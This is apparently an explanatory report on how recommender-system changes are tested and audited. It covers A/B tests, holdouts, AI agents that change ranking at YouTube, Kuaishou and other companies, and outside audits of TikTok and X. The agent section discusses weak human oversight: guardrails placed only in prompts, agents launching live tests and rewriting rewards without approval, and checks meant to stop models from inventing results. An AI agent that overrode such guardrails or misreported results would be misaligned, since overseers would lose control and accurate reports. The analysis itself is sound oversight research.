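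An A/B test assumes that treating one user doesn't affect another, but people on a social network see what others share. Suppose each share of a post leads on average to 0.8 further shares. A post that one person shares then collects 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares in all. Suppose a new ranking weight makes people 10% more likely to share what they see. In a test on 1% of users, almost everything in their feeds still comes from people without the change, so the operator measures about 10% more sharing. Once everybody has the new weight, each share leads to 0.88 more, and the total rises to 1 / (1 − 0.88) = 8.3, an increase of 67%.

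Tests on a small group of readers also can't show how creators will respond to a ranking change. When only 1% of the audience has the new weight, a creator gains almost nothing by writing more provocative posts, and probably doesn't know about the test. After full launch, creators can see what succeeds and adapt. In 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", which gave more prominence to posts with long comments. According to research that Pattrn cites, the change appeared to promote existing harmful content and encourage people to create more.

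Effects can also build up over months. Experts told Sigerson and colleagues that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures 29% of the eventual effect. An effect can also last longer when the ranking system trains on users' new reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign for a social purpose. The ranking system learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and their engagement was still different after the campaign ended.

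### What holdouts add

A holdout can detect slow effects because the operator keeps the comparison group for months or years. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality corrections. The missing corrections were mainly demotions of clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A test of ordinary length would have suggested that the corrections were bad for business. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

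Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted weren't very worried about reversals and thought published work exaggerates them, because surprising results are more interesting. But they named changes to quality signals as one of the exceptions, and these are often the changes an operator makes to reduce harm. The evidence is also limited, because operators tend to end a test early when its results look bad and so know little about how those results would have developed.

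Operators rarely run a separate holdout for each change, because each holdout requires them to maintain an old version of the system and withhold improvements from some users. Instead, they often test many changes together. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix did this with its 2025 updates by keeping a small control group on the earlier recommender. This "cumulative holdback" measures the updates' combined effect but can't show which update was responsible.

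A holdout doesn't solve the other two problems. Its members still see posts that other users have shared and that creators have adapted to the new ranking. If the reply weight makes posts across the platform more provocative, the holdout will see some of those posts too, and the measured difference between the groups will understate the effect. Assigning whole countries to each version would help, but an operator has few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

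### Twitter's holdout study

The best-known public study of a holdout comes from Twitter (now X). When the company introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological feed. By 2020 this group included nearly two million accounts active every day. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the group with a 4% sample of the other users, who had the personalised feed.

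"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets from 3,634 accounts of elected legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between April and August 2020. For each party, it calculated how much more likely users with the personalised feed were to see at least one of the party's tweets than users without it. An amplification of 0% means both groups were equally likely to see one, and 100% means the personalised group was twice as likely. Personalisation amplified every party, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than the largest on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, followed by the United Kingdom, at 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically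 significant.

The researchers found no significant link between individual politicians' amplification and their party, so the group results do not show that the system favoured each right-wing politician. The group and individual results can differ because politicians share followers. If personalisation shows posts by ten members of one party to the same people, the party reaches fewer users in total than if each member reaches a different audience. Contrary to a common belief, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

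Members of the holdout group still saw tweets that users with personalised feeds had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the system under study had changed repeatedly, partly because of the experiment. X has since replaced the ranking system that the experiment measured.

Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, could not say why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use the platform differently, and left the question to further study. Their experiment compared the whole personalised feed with an unpersonalised one. To find the cause, Twitter would have had to vary the parts of the ranking separately, for example by removing one input at a time for different random groups of users.

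## Who checks the changes when AI agents write them?

An engineer who wants to change a ranking system usually writes the code and brings the test results to colleagues for review. In 2026, engineers at Google, NetEase, Meta, Kuaishou and Alibaba described systems in which AI agents do much of this work. An AI agent is a large language model that can write code, run it and choose its next step from the results. People still approve some of the changes, but the stage at which they do so varies by company, and some companies don't specify it.

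### How YouTube's agents work

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe how Google uses its Gemini models to improve the ranking on YouTube's video watch page. They split the problem into two levels. On the lower level, ordinary training adjusts the ranking model's parameters, θ, to fit a proxy reward, which is a formula that turns recorded behaviour such as watch time and survey answers into a number. On the upper level, the agents search for the best configuration, Φ. This covers the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training), the architecture of the neural network and the reward formula itself:

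θ*(Φ) = the parameters θ that minimise the training loss under configuration Φ

Φ* = the configuration Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the business metrics YouTube measures in live tests, G for system costs, and C for the limit on those costs. Wang and colleagues give only training as an example of such a cost, so the formula accounts for harm to users only if it shows up in the business metrics. The two levels are necessary because the reward is only a proxy, and the business metrics take days or weeks to respond, while training takes hours.

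An offline agent looks for promising configurations. It wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results. When it changes the optimiser or the architecture, it can compare candidates by their loss. It can't compare rewards this way, because changing the reward changes what the loss measures. A model that only has to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction. The agent instead searches the user logs for patterns, such as people watching shared videos for longer, and writes a reward formula based on them. It then checks how well the new model's scores match some desirable behaviour, such as long watches.

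Once a day, an online agent chooses which configurations to test on real users. It ranks all the candidates by their expected effect on the business metrics, trains the best few, assigns them a share of YouTube's traffic and collects the results. If a candidate drops out of the top group, the agent ends its test. Both agents read a shared Experiment Journal, which lists past configurations with their offline scores and any live results. This helps them avoid changes that look good offline but have already failed with users.

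### Results and a new reward

On a YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches people had made by hand in the previous six months. On a metric for the part of the app under test, they beat 73%. The gains were small, as they usually are on a mature product. Of the seven improvements Wang and colleagues list for this part of YouTube, four had a statistically significant YouTube-wide effect, and the largest was 0.06%. The comparison covers only the successes, and the researchers don't name the metrics or report how many of the agents' candidates failed.

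The agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. In two weeks, they also found values for four reward settings that engineers had failed to tune in several months. The agents had no offline score for these settings, so they had to try each combination on live users.

One of the agents' successes was a new reward formula. The old one had the form (A + B) × C, and the agent added a multiplier, F, based on whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In the published version, F starts at 1 and falls towards a minimum as some quantity rises, but Google has blanked out the quantity. If it were minutes of inactivity, and F fell by 0.1 for each minute, a video left running for four idle minutes would earn only 60% of its former reward. This may well be better for viewers, but it means an agent changed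 what counts as a good outcome for YouTube's ranking model.

### Where people approve a change

YouTube's engineers are needed to give the offline agent an initial research idea and to review the metrics from the live tests. In between, the online agent chooses which models to test on users, and Wang and colleagues describe no human approval at that stage. They also don't say who takes part in the final review or whether the reviewers have a formal veto.

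The online agent receives its guardrails for live tests as written instructions in its prompt, such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". A language model can overlook an instruction like this, whereas ordinary code can block a test from starting whatever the model outputs. Wang and colleagues mention strict guardrails as a feature of live systems, so Google may well enforce some limits in its testing software, but they describe no mechanism outside the prompt. They also don't report how the guardrail metrics changed.

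NetEase gives its agents less freedom. AutoLR, which works on feeds in the company's DASHEN app, runs on its own until it has packaged a candidate that did well offline. Engineers then choose which packages enter an A/B test, and people decide on full release in a launch review. Zhang and colleagues also put the guardrails in separate programs that the language model can't override. These run the training, extract the metrics and reject any candidate that breaks a limit. Over several months, AutoLR completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and nine launch reviews recorded gains in live tests.

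At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a human reviewer can approve, revise, defer or reject each shortlisted idea before AI agents write any code, according to *AgentX* (2026). The agents then write the code behind a switch that is off by default, assign users to the test and expand it in stages. A whitelist stops them from changing settings outside their remit. Kuaishou's engineers mention a production review of the code but don't say who does it. A severe guardrail breach blocks a change. If the breach is moderate, the change goes to human reviewers, who may approve the change if the gain is large enough.

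Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that works on the models that rank advertisements. An engineer confirms the agent's plan and computing budget before it starts. It can then work for weeks and deal with routine failures without asking anyone. Three engineers now cover eight models, where each model used to need two. Meta reserves "final approvals" for people but doesn't say who approves a live test. With Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), the agent can also write the low-level code that runs models on the company's chips.

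*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, describing "human-free operation" for a system at Alibaba's international e-commerce business. But the loop it describes ends with offline training and evaluation, so the claim covers only that work. The team then deployed the resulting model in a seven-day A/B test on an advertising platform, with 20% of users in each group, and advertising revenue rose by 1.85%. The paper does not say who approved the test.

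| System | Who approves a live test? | Who approves a full launch? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents | The online agent chooses; no human approval described | Engineers review the metrics; formal approval not described |
| AutoLR (NetEase) | Engineers | People at a launch review |
| Ranking Engineer Agent (Meta) | Not stated | People give "final approvals" |
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | A person approves the idea; agents then write the code and run the test | A launch review; members not stated |
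| EvoRec (Alibaba) | Not stated | Not stated |

These descriptions all come from the companies' own staff, who have reasons to present their systems as both autonomous and safe.

### What agents tend to change

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in China and Singapore, tested AI agents under equal conditions. For each of six recommendation tasks, agents received a working model, one graphics processor and 12 hours to improve the model. The researchers combined three language models with three sets of agent software, ran most of the possible pairings three times on each task and kept the final test answers hidden. The agents consistently beat the starting model on five of the six tasks, and the average gain over all six was 16.1%.

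The gains varied widely by task. They averaged 29.2% on generative recommendation, a newer method with more room for improvement, but only 3.1% on predicting clicks, which is closer to what most feed-ranking models do. On the one task that combined search with recommendation, five of the seven pairings made the model worse. All the tests were offline, on public datasets, so they don't show how users would have reacted.

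Tian and colleagues also had a language model sort the agents' 4,425 experiments by type. Engineering refinements made up 91.7%, and only 1.0% changed the objective a model is trained to meet. When the researchers supplied ideas from published papers and competition winners, the agents scored on average 13.35% higher than with their own ideas. The agents seem to be much better at implementing ideas than at coming up with them.

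Fifty-nine percent of all the experiments combined several models into one, an engineering refinement that adds to the entanglement Sculley and colleagues described. If an agent adds a model every time it needs a small gain, people could be left with a more accurate system that is harder to change.

### Do written records make the changes easier to check?

Agents can record every attempt and apply the same checks each time, which people under deadline pressure often don't. *AgentX* describes an agent at Kuaishou that must state, before a training run, why a change should work and what the logs should show if it does. Ordinary code then reads the accuracy figures, so the language model can't invent them. In one run, a new component appeared to raise accuracy slightly, but the logs showed that its output had stayed close to zero. The system did not count the gain, which a hurried engineer might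 have accepted. After a one-line repair, the component worked and the improvement was about seven times larger.

But records help only if they are complete. Although Zhang and colleagues had 4,250 log entries from AutoLR, the archive didn't fully link the offline experiments to the versions that reached live tests, and they couldn't always establish which acceptance threshold had applied. Someone investigating a bad launch would need both pieces of information.

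Checks can also be switched off. AutoLR had an optional control that could raise the acceptance threshold when results varied a lot between runs, but it was disabled in the configuration that Zhang and colleagues audited. A single lucky run could therefore become the new baseline. Suppose the agents try 500 changes that have no effect, remeasuring the baseline each time, and 4% pass by chance. The system then contains 20 useless changes that are logged as improvements. People would probably notice this sooner if they had written the changes themselves.

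Kuaishou's agents also rewrite one another's instructions. Software runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the new one if it scores higher and passes a safety check, with no human approval described. This comparison guards against bad edits. In one case, the language model that judged the results misdiagnosed a failure, and the resulting edit lowered the score from 3.67 to 1.80. The system is designed to reject such edits. But the scores also come from a language model, so the comparison would not catch an error that the model consistently misses.

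### Can reviewers keep up?

In three weeks, Kuaishou's agents produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed the checks before coding, 100 became live tests and 10 qualified for full release. Reviewers can easily read ten release proposals, but the live tests are a bigger problem. Ninety of them changed some people's feeds without qualifying for release. The number running at once rose from 15 to 60 during the trial, while an engineer working by hand typically ran one or two.

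The checks before testing seem to have rejected ideas mainly for practical reasons. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 64.7% needed a setting that another experiment was already using. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, were rejected as weak hypotheses, guardrail risks or tests likely to show nothing. More may have had these problems, since Kuaishou recorded only one reason for each idea and checked for conflicts first. The company also scores its agents' code, and 18% of the score depends on nobody having had to intervene. This is a sensible way to measure how often the agents need help, but it gives a team that wants high scores a reason not to intervene.

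At current volumes, a large company could still have people read every change, so the lack of human review is mostly a choice about cost for now. Spending an hour on each of YouTube's roughly 100 weekly experiments would occupy two or three full-time reviewers. Wang and colleagues instead report zero engineering hours per experiment as a benefit.

More reviewers would not solve the problem of agents writing the reward. The new formula is short and an engineer can read it, whereas X's engineers can't do the same with their transformer's predictions. But reading the formula doesn't reveal what a model trained on it will learn to promote. The agents judge a new reward by its effect on business metrics in A/B tests, which can miss slow effects and creators' responses. YouTube's system also tries many configurations on users and builds on the most successful. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues,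 a similar outer loop sped up the drift in users' interests. Nobody has shown that YouTube's system has this effect, but a reviewer who sees only the final metrics couldn't detect it.

Some operators don't let agents change the goal. AutoLR's programs reject any proposal that alters the frozen objective or the evaluation code. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system in which people set the objective, the validation metric and the permitted kinds of edit before the agents begin. An operator could also let agents propose new rewards but require a person to approve each one before it reaches users. About 44 of the 4,425 experiments that Tian and colleagues sorted changed the objective, few enough for careful review, although a system with an agent assigned to rewards, like YouTube's, would produce more. If YouTube barred agents from changing the reward,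 it would lose some improvements. Of the seven on its watch page, the two that changed the reward brought the largest gains on that page's metric.

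## What can outsiders learn by observing what a system shows?

The engineers, reviewers and AI agents described so far all work inside the company that runs the system. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators rarely have its code or logs, so they study the feeds it produces.

Even seeing those feeds is difficult. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same edition for every reader, a platform assembles a different feed for each user at each visit and publishes no record of them. Only the operator can see them all. Paddy Leerssen argued in Verfassungsblog's *Algorithm Centrism in the DSA’s Regulation of Recommender Systems* (2022) that calling these systems "black boxes" understates the problem, because people can at least see what comes out of a black box. People who post get little more than a count of views, which doesn't show whether viewers came through recommendations, subscriptions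 or links from elsewhere. The DSA requires the largest platforms to document the advertisements they carry and whom these reach, but it has no equivalent requirement for ordinary posts.

### Scraped posts and donated records

The simplest method is scraping, using software to copy posts from a platform's public pages. Researchers supply search terms or account names and record the posts they find, along with their dates, likes and shares. This shows what is on the platform and what became popular, but not who saw it or how much the ranking contributed to its popularity. Several studies of Twitter, for example, found that emotional tweets drew more engagement. The ranking may have promoted them, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may also have chosen to follow accounts that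 write such tweets.

Data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records or a recording of their feed, gets closer to what people see. In the European Union, privacy law entitles people to a copy of their data, and the copy TikTok provides includes the videos they watched. These records capture real behaviour, and researchers have used them to show that people don't finish most of the TikTok videos they start.

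Researchers who use donated records can't control what the donors did. Suppose one donor's feed fills up with diet videos and another's doesn't. The cause could be the first donor's age, the videos she lingered on or whatever was popular that week, and researchers can't tell which from the records alone. Donors are also volunteers, who may not use the app the way other people do.

### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

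In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system shows them. Because they decide everything the accounts do, they can change one behaviour and keep the rest the same. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used this method to find out which user actions affect TikTok's feed. One of their tests asked whether watching some videos for longer changes what TikTok shows next:

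1. The researchers created two new accounts, both apparently in the United States, and started them at the same time.
2. The control account watched every video once, up to a limit of two minutes. The other account did the same, except that it watched videos with certain hashtags, mostly about food, pets, games and comedy, for four times their length.
3. Each account scrolled through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.
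4. Software recorded every video's hashtags, creator and number of plays.

The researchers then compared the two feeds by their hashtags, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity of two videos = hashtags they share / all the different hashtags they carry

If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, their similarity is 20%. The similarity of two feeds is the average similarity across all pairs of videos with one from each feed.

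A low figure proves nothing by itself, because TikTok's feeds differ even when users behave identically. To measure this noise, the researchers ran two accounts that did exactly the same things. Their feeds had an average similarity of only 10%, while the videos within a single account's feed had a similarity of about 20%. Each account had drifted towards its own mix of videos without doing anything to cause it. The effect of the extra watching is therefore what remains after subtracting the noise:

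estimated effect = similarity of two identical accounts − similarity of the control and the changed account

If identical accounts had a similarity of 10% and the test pair 7%, the estimate would be three percentage points. But one test pair would not be enough to trust that estimate. Similarity among control accounts with the same set-up ranged from 2% to 28%, so a pair could easily score 7% by chance.

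Repeated runs solve this, but it can take many of them. Suppose the similarity of such pairs typically varies by six points around its average (the standard deviation). The rule operators use to plan A/B tests, n = 16 × variance / difference², then gives 16 × 36 / 9 = 64 pairs of each kind to detect a three-point effect reliably. Mosnar and colleagues ran most of their 17 set-ups with one pair of accounts and repeated four with a second pair. They found no significant differences between the repeats, but so few runs can reveal only large effects.

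Researchers can also give the platform different personal details for each account in a pair. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired accounts of minors and adults with the same interests to test the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Over ten days, three pairs received 7,095 TikTok videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. On the minors' accounts, the advertisements that TikTok sells showed no sign of profiling. Promotional videos by influencers and brands, which fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement, did match the minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than the formal advertisements shown to adults matched theirs. The study shows that this can happen, but six accounts are too few to show how often it happens to teenagers in general.

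Researchers know everything a sock puppet account has done, so they can also check whether what a platform tells its users is true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations with "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier sock-puppet studies of TikTok, published in 2022 and 2024. One study's published code was incomplete, and the link to the other's code didn't work. Some of the original accounts had simulated interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the work, and it banned five of the accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so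 quickly that the researchers had to give up.

The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video added little. But in early 2025 watching had the strongest effect, and watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it once. The similarity between identical accounts had also fallen, from 35% in the 2022 study to 10%.

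TikTok may well have changed its ranking, but the researchers had also changed the hashtags and corrected a flaw in the original design, in which some accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts received, so nobody could check whether the ranking had changed or only the videos available on TikTok.

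A further check also cast doubt on the new results. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website. If those actions never reached the ranking system, the audit could not have measured their effect, and the finding that watching matters more than following may be true only of TikTok's website.

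The choice of similarity measure also affected the results, so an auditor could honestly report either a huge or a moderate effect of location from the same videos. By Jaccard similarity, feeds in most other countries resembled the American feeds about a tenth as much as the American feeds resembled each other. Under a looser measure, which counts one shared hashtag or part of a hashtag as a full match, similarity to the American feeds was around 65%, compared with 80–90% among the American feeds themselves.

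Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeating audits over time with published code and data. A regulator would need repeated audits to tell whether a platform had fixed a problem, since that requires comparing feeds from before and after the change.

### AI agents as audit accounts

Scripted accounts imitate people crudely, for example by watching every pet video four times. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, controlled the accounts according to 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home city, education and political outlook based on census and survey data. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author,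 read the replies or ignore it.

Each account had eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. Together they recorded more than 200,000 posts. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the ranked feed:

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
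|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The percentages are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The ranked feed also includes posts from strangers, which the chronological feed mostly lacks, so the figures reflect both which posts X selects and how it orders them.

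The researchers also tested whether X responds to who users appear to be. Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. Twenty kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each displayed a different age, gender or location. Across all personas, only two of the 18 average effects met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither did after correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects met the usual threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Further tests suggested that some of these effects were real and pointed in opposite directions for different personas, but the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

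Simulated users may not behave like real ones. When GPT-4o simulates a 60-year-old conservative, it likes the posts it predicts such a person would like. Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents don't have to be faithful copies of people, as long as they behave consistently across accounts and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds.

This answer works well for the profile tests, because all 80 accounts of a persona share the same distortions, which largely cancel out in the comparison. It works less well for the table. If GPT-4o, when playing a progressive, opened the replies under outrageous posts more often than real progressives do, X would have shown it more of them, and the 80% figure would partly reflect GPT-4o's exaggerated version of a progressive. The researchers acknowledge that the model's habits may have affected the size of the results. They had also told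 the agents to react to at least one post in five, and every account was new.

### Asking users what they want to see

Studies with real users avoid this objection. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension, a small program that can read or alter web pages. The extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

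The study compared two feeds for the same person at the same time, so whom that person follows can't explain the differences. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

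Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Ranked tweets did slightly better than chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but ranked political tweets did worse than chronological political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. For political tweets at least, time spent did not reliably indicate what people said they wanted.

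The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. A platform might do better, since the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking.

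The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because Twitter's ranking had for years influenced whom people followed and what authors learned to write. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study measured only their immediate reactions.

### Reordering X from the outside

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed participants' For You feeds without X's help. Their browser extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The software reordered posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes and returned the feed about three seconds later.

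The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. During the three-day baseline, these hostile posts made up about 11% of people's feeds. For the next week, one experiment with 727 people moved the posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. A second experiment with 529 people added such posts and raised exposure by 23%. The extension could only reorder what X had already sent, so the researchers took the additional posts from other participants' feeds.

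Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American polarisation, but it is small on a 100-point scale, and the margins of error allow for effects from almost nothing to more than four points. Anger, measured by surveys inside the feed, also changed by about five points, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

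Neither experiment found a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that a platform could probably demote such posts without losing much engagement. An operator might not be convinced, because a study of this size can't detect the small changes that matter to a large platform.

Random assignment makes this good evidence of how the posts affected people, at least for politically engaged Americans who used X in a desktop browser during an election campaign. It reveals less about X's own ranking, which supplied the original feeds but which the researchers did not vary. As in an ordinary A/B test, the people writing posts also had no reason to adapt to the change.

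### From behaviour to cause

Observation can establish how a system treated particular users at a particular time. Explaining why is much harder, as a second analysis of Milli's data illustrates. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted whose accounts appeared in their feeds. The ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones, which might suggest that Twitter favoured their politics.

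But the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Right-leaning accounts may have gained because they posted the kind of content the ranking promoted, or because the platform's owner paid attention to them.

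This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and Efstratiou and colleagues don't claim to have proved a cause. Similar feeds could have come from a rule that favoured right-leaning accounts, a boost for anyone Musk replied to, or a model that had learned that agitating posts attract replies. Twitter's engineers could have used A/B tests to tell which, but outsiders could only look for signs of each in the system's output. Published code can sometimes help them rule out a suspected mechanism.

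Because of this difficulty, Leerssen suggests that regulators may for now do better to hold platforms responsible for outcomes than for the logic of their algorithms. For example, researchers can run pairs of accounts to check whether TikTok shows minors profiled advertisements, without knowing how its system works. If they find such advertisements, TikTok's engineers still have to work out which part of the system to change.

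## Do published code and mandatory audits let outsiders verify a system?

Researchers who can only observe feeds have to guess what causes the patterns they find. Source code should help, but auditors have rarely had access to it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, an audit of news apps, inspected source code directly. Their own audit of X tests how much an outsider can learn from published code. In the European Union, the DSA also provides for yearly audits, explanations for regulators and data for researchers, which depend less on an operator's goodwill.

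### Tracing a feed back to its sources

Bekavac and Mayer audited Twitter's old repository as X updated it in September 2025. It had about 615,000 lines, so reading all of it was impractical and would still have missed the weights, thresholds and prompts that X left out. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished feed and worked backwards.

The researchers' analysis of the spam filter shows how this works. They first listed the components that X's help pages and staff had described as live or recently changed, including Grok's labels. They then opened the code that assembles the feed, followed its connections to the filter that removes posts labelled as spam, and checked that the current feed pipeline could reach this filter. Next they traced the label to a store of saved answers, which an unpublished program fills. They could trace it no further, so they recorded a "dead-end",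 a point where code in use depends on something missing from the release.

Checking whether code is still in use prevents false accusations. The repository still contains filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses, but they belong to a 2023 pipeline that the 2025 feed no longer calls. An auditor who missed this might accuse X of hiding its rivals' links. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and trace references, then verified every claim about the code themselves. They could follow only the connections in the released code, which may differ from those on X's servers.

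They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example from X's 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that turns an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers posts from unfollowed accounts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
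| III: interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

With a Class I component, anyone can redo the calculation. X derives an account's reputation from the network of who follows whom, which gives a small raw number, and converts it like this:

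reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw number), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

A raw number of 0.001 gives a reputation of 94, and 0.0001 gives 82. A further adjustment lowers the score of accounts that follow many more people than follow them. But in the 2025 feed, this score is only an input to the ranking model, so an outsider can calculate an account's reputation and still not know whether it helps the account's posts.

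### What X left out

The audit found 13 dead-ends. Six fall into Class III and four into Class IV, including the ranking models and the definitions of Grok's labels. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that most of the components that determine what X filters and how it ranks posts are in these two classes. The other three dead-ends are Class II gaps, which X could close by publishing a file of values. One of these is especially important because it covers the 30 score weights.

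In the release, all those weights are set to zero. Every post would then score zero, so these can't be the values X used. Every other default, including the switches for the Grok filters, may also differ from what X used.

One of the missing definitions concerns politics. When the Grok layer is on, it attaches 13 labels and other annotations to each post, including whether the post is left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for measurement and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment. But the software can count how many posts of each leaning a user receives and log the totals with that user's ID, although this logging is off by default. Because the release omits the settings and the programs that read the logs, an auditor can't tell whether X uses these records for advertising,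 profiling or training other models. European law specially protects data about political opinions, and the DSA bans advertisements based on profiling with such data.

Without the criteria behind labels such as "spam", auditors also can't tell how often legitimate posts get one, because a label's name doesn't show what it is applied to. For example, Bekavac and Mayer mention a list of blocked websites in files from Meta's AI agent Muse. The list, identified to the agent as a "safety blocklist", included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

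The 2025 code gives posts in the evergreen table additional ways of being retrieved, including across national borders, though the 48-hour age limit still applies to them. These routes were off by default and carried the names of experiments. The release doesn't contain the program that fills the table, so an auditor can't find out who or what selects the posts, or by which criteria.

Outsiders can't measure how the paid checkmark affects the ranking model's scores. A recommendation service from 2023, which the push notification code still calls, puts paying users' posts first by default. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that if a subscription buys reach, the platform must label the boosted posts as advertising.

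X has reasons to keep some of this private, since competitors could copy its ranking and spammers could use exact moderation thresholds to avoid detection. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any large platform will withhold some material on these grounds, but an outsider can't tell from the release whether those grounds justify a particular omission.

### What the later releases added

X has published code in two repositories. The older one dates from March 2023, and Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to it, in July 2023 and September 2025. The January 2026 rewrite, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't audit, is in a new repository under the name of xAI, Musk's AI company.

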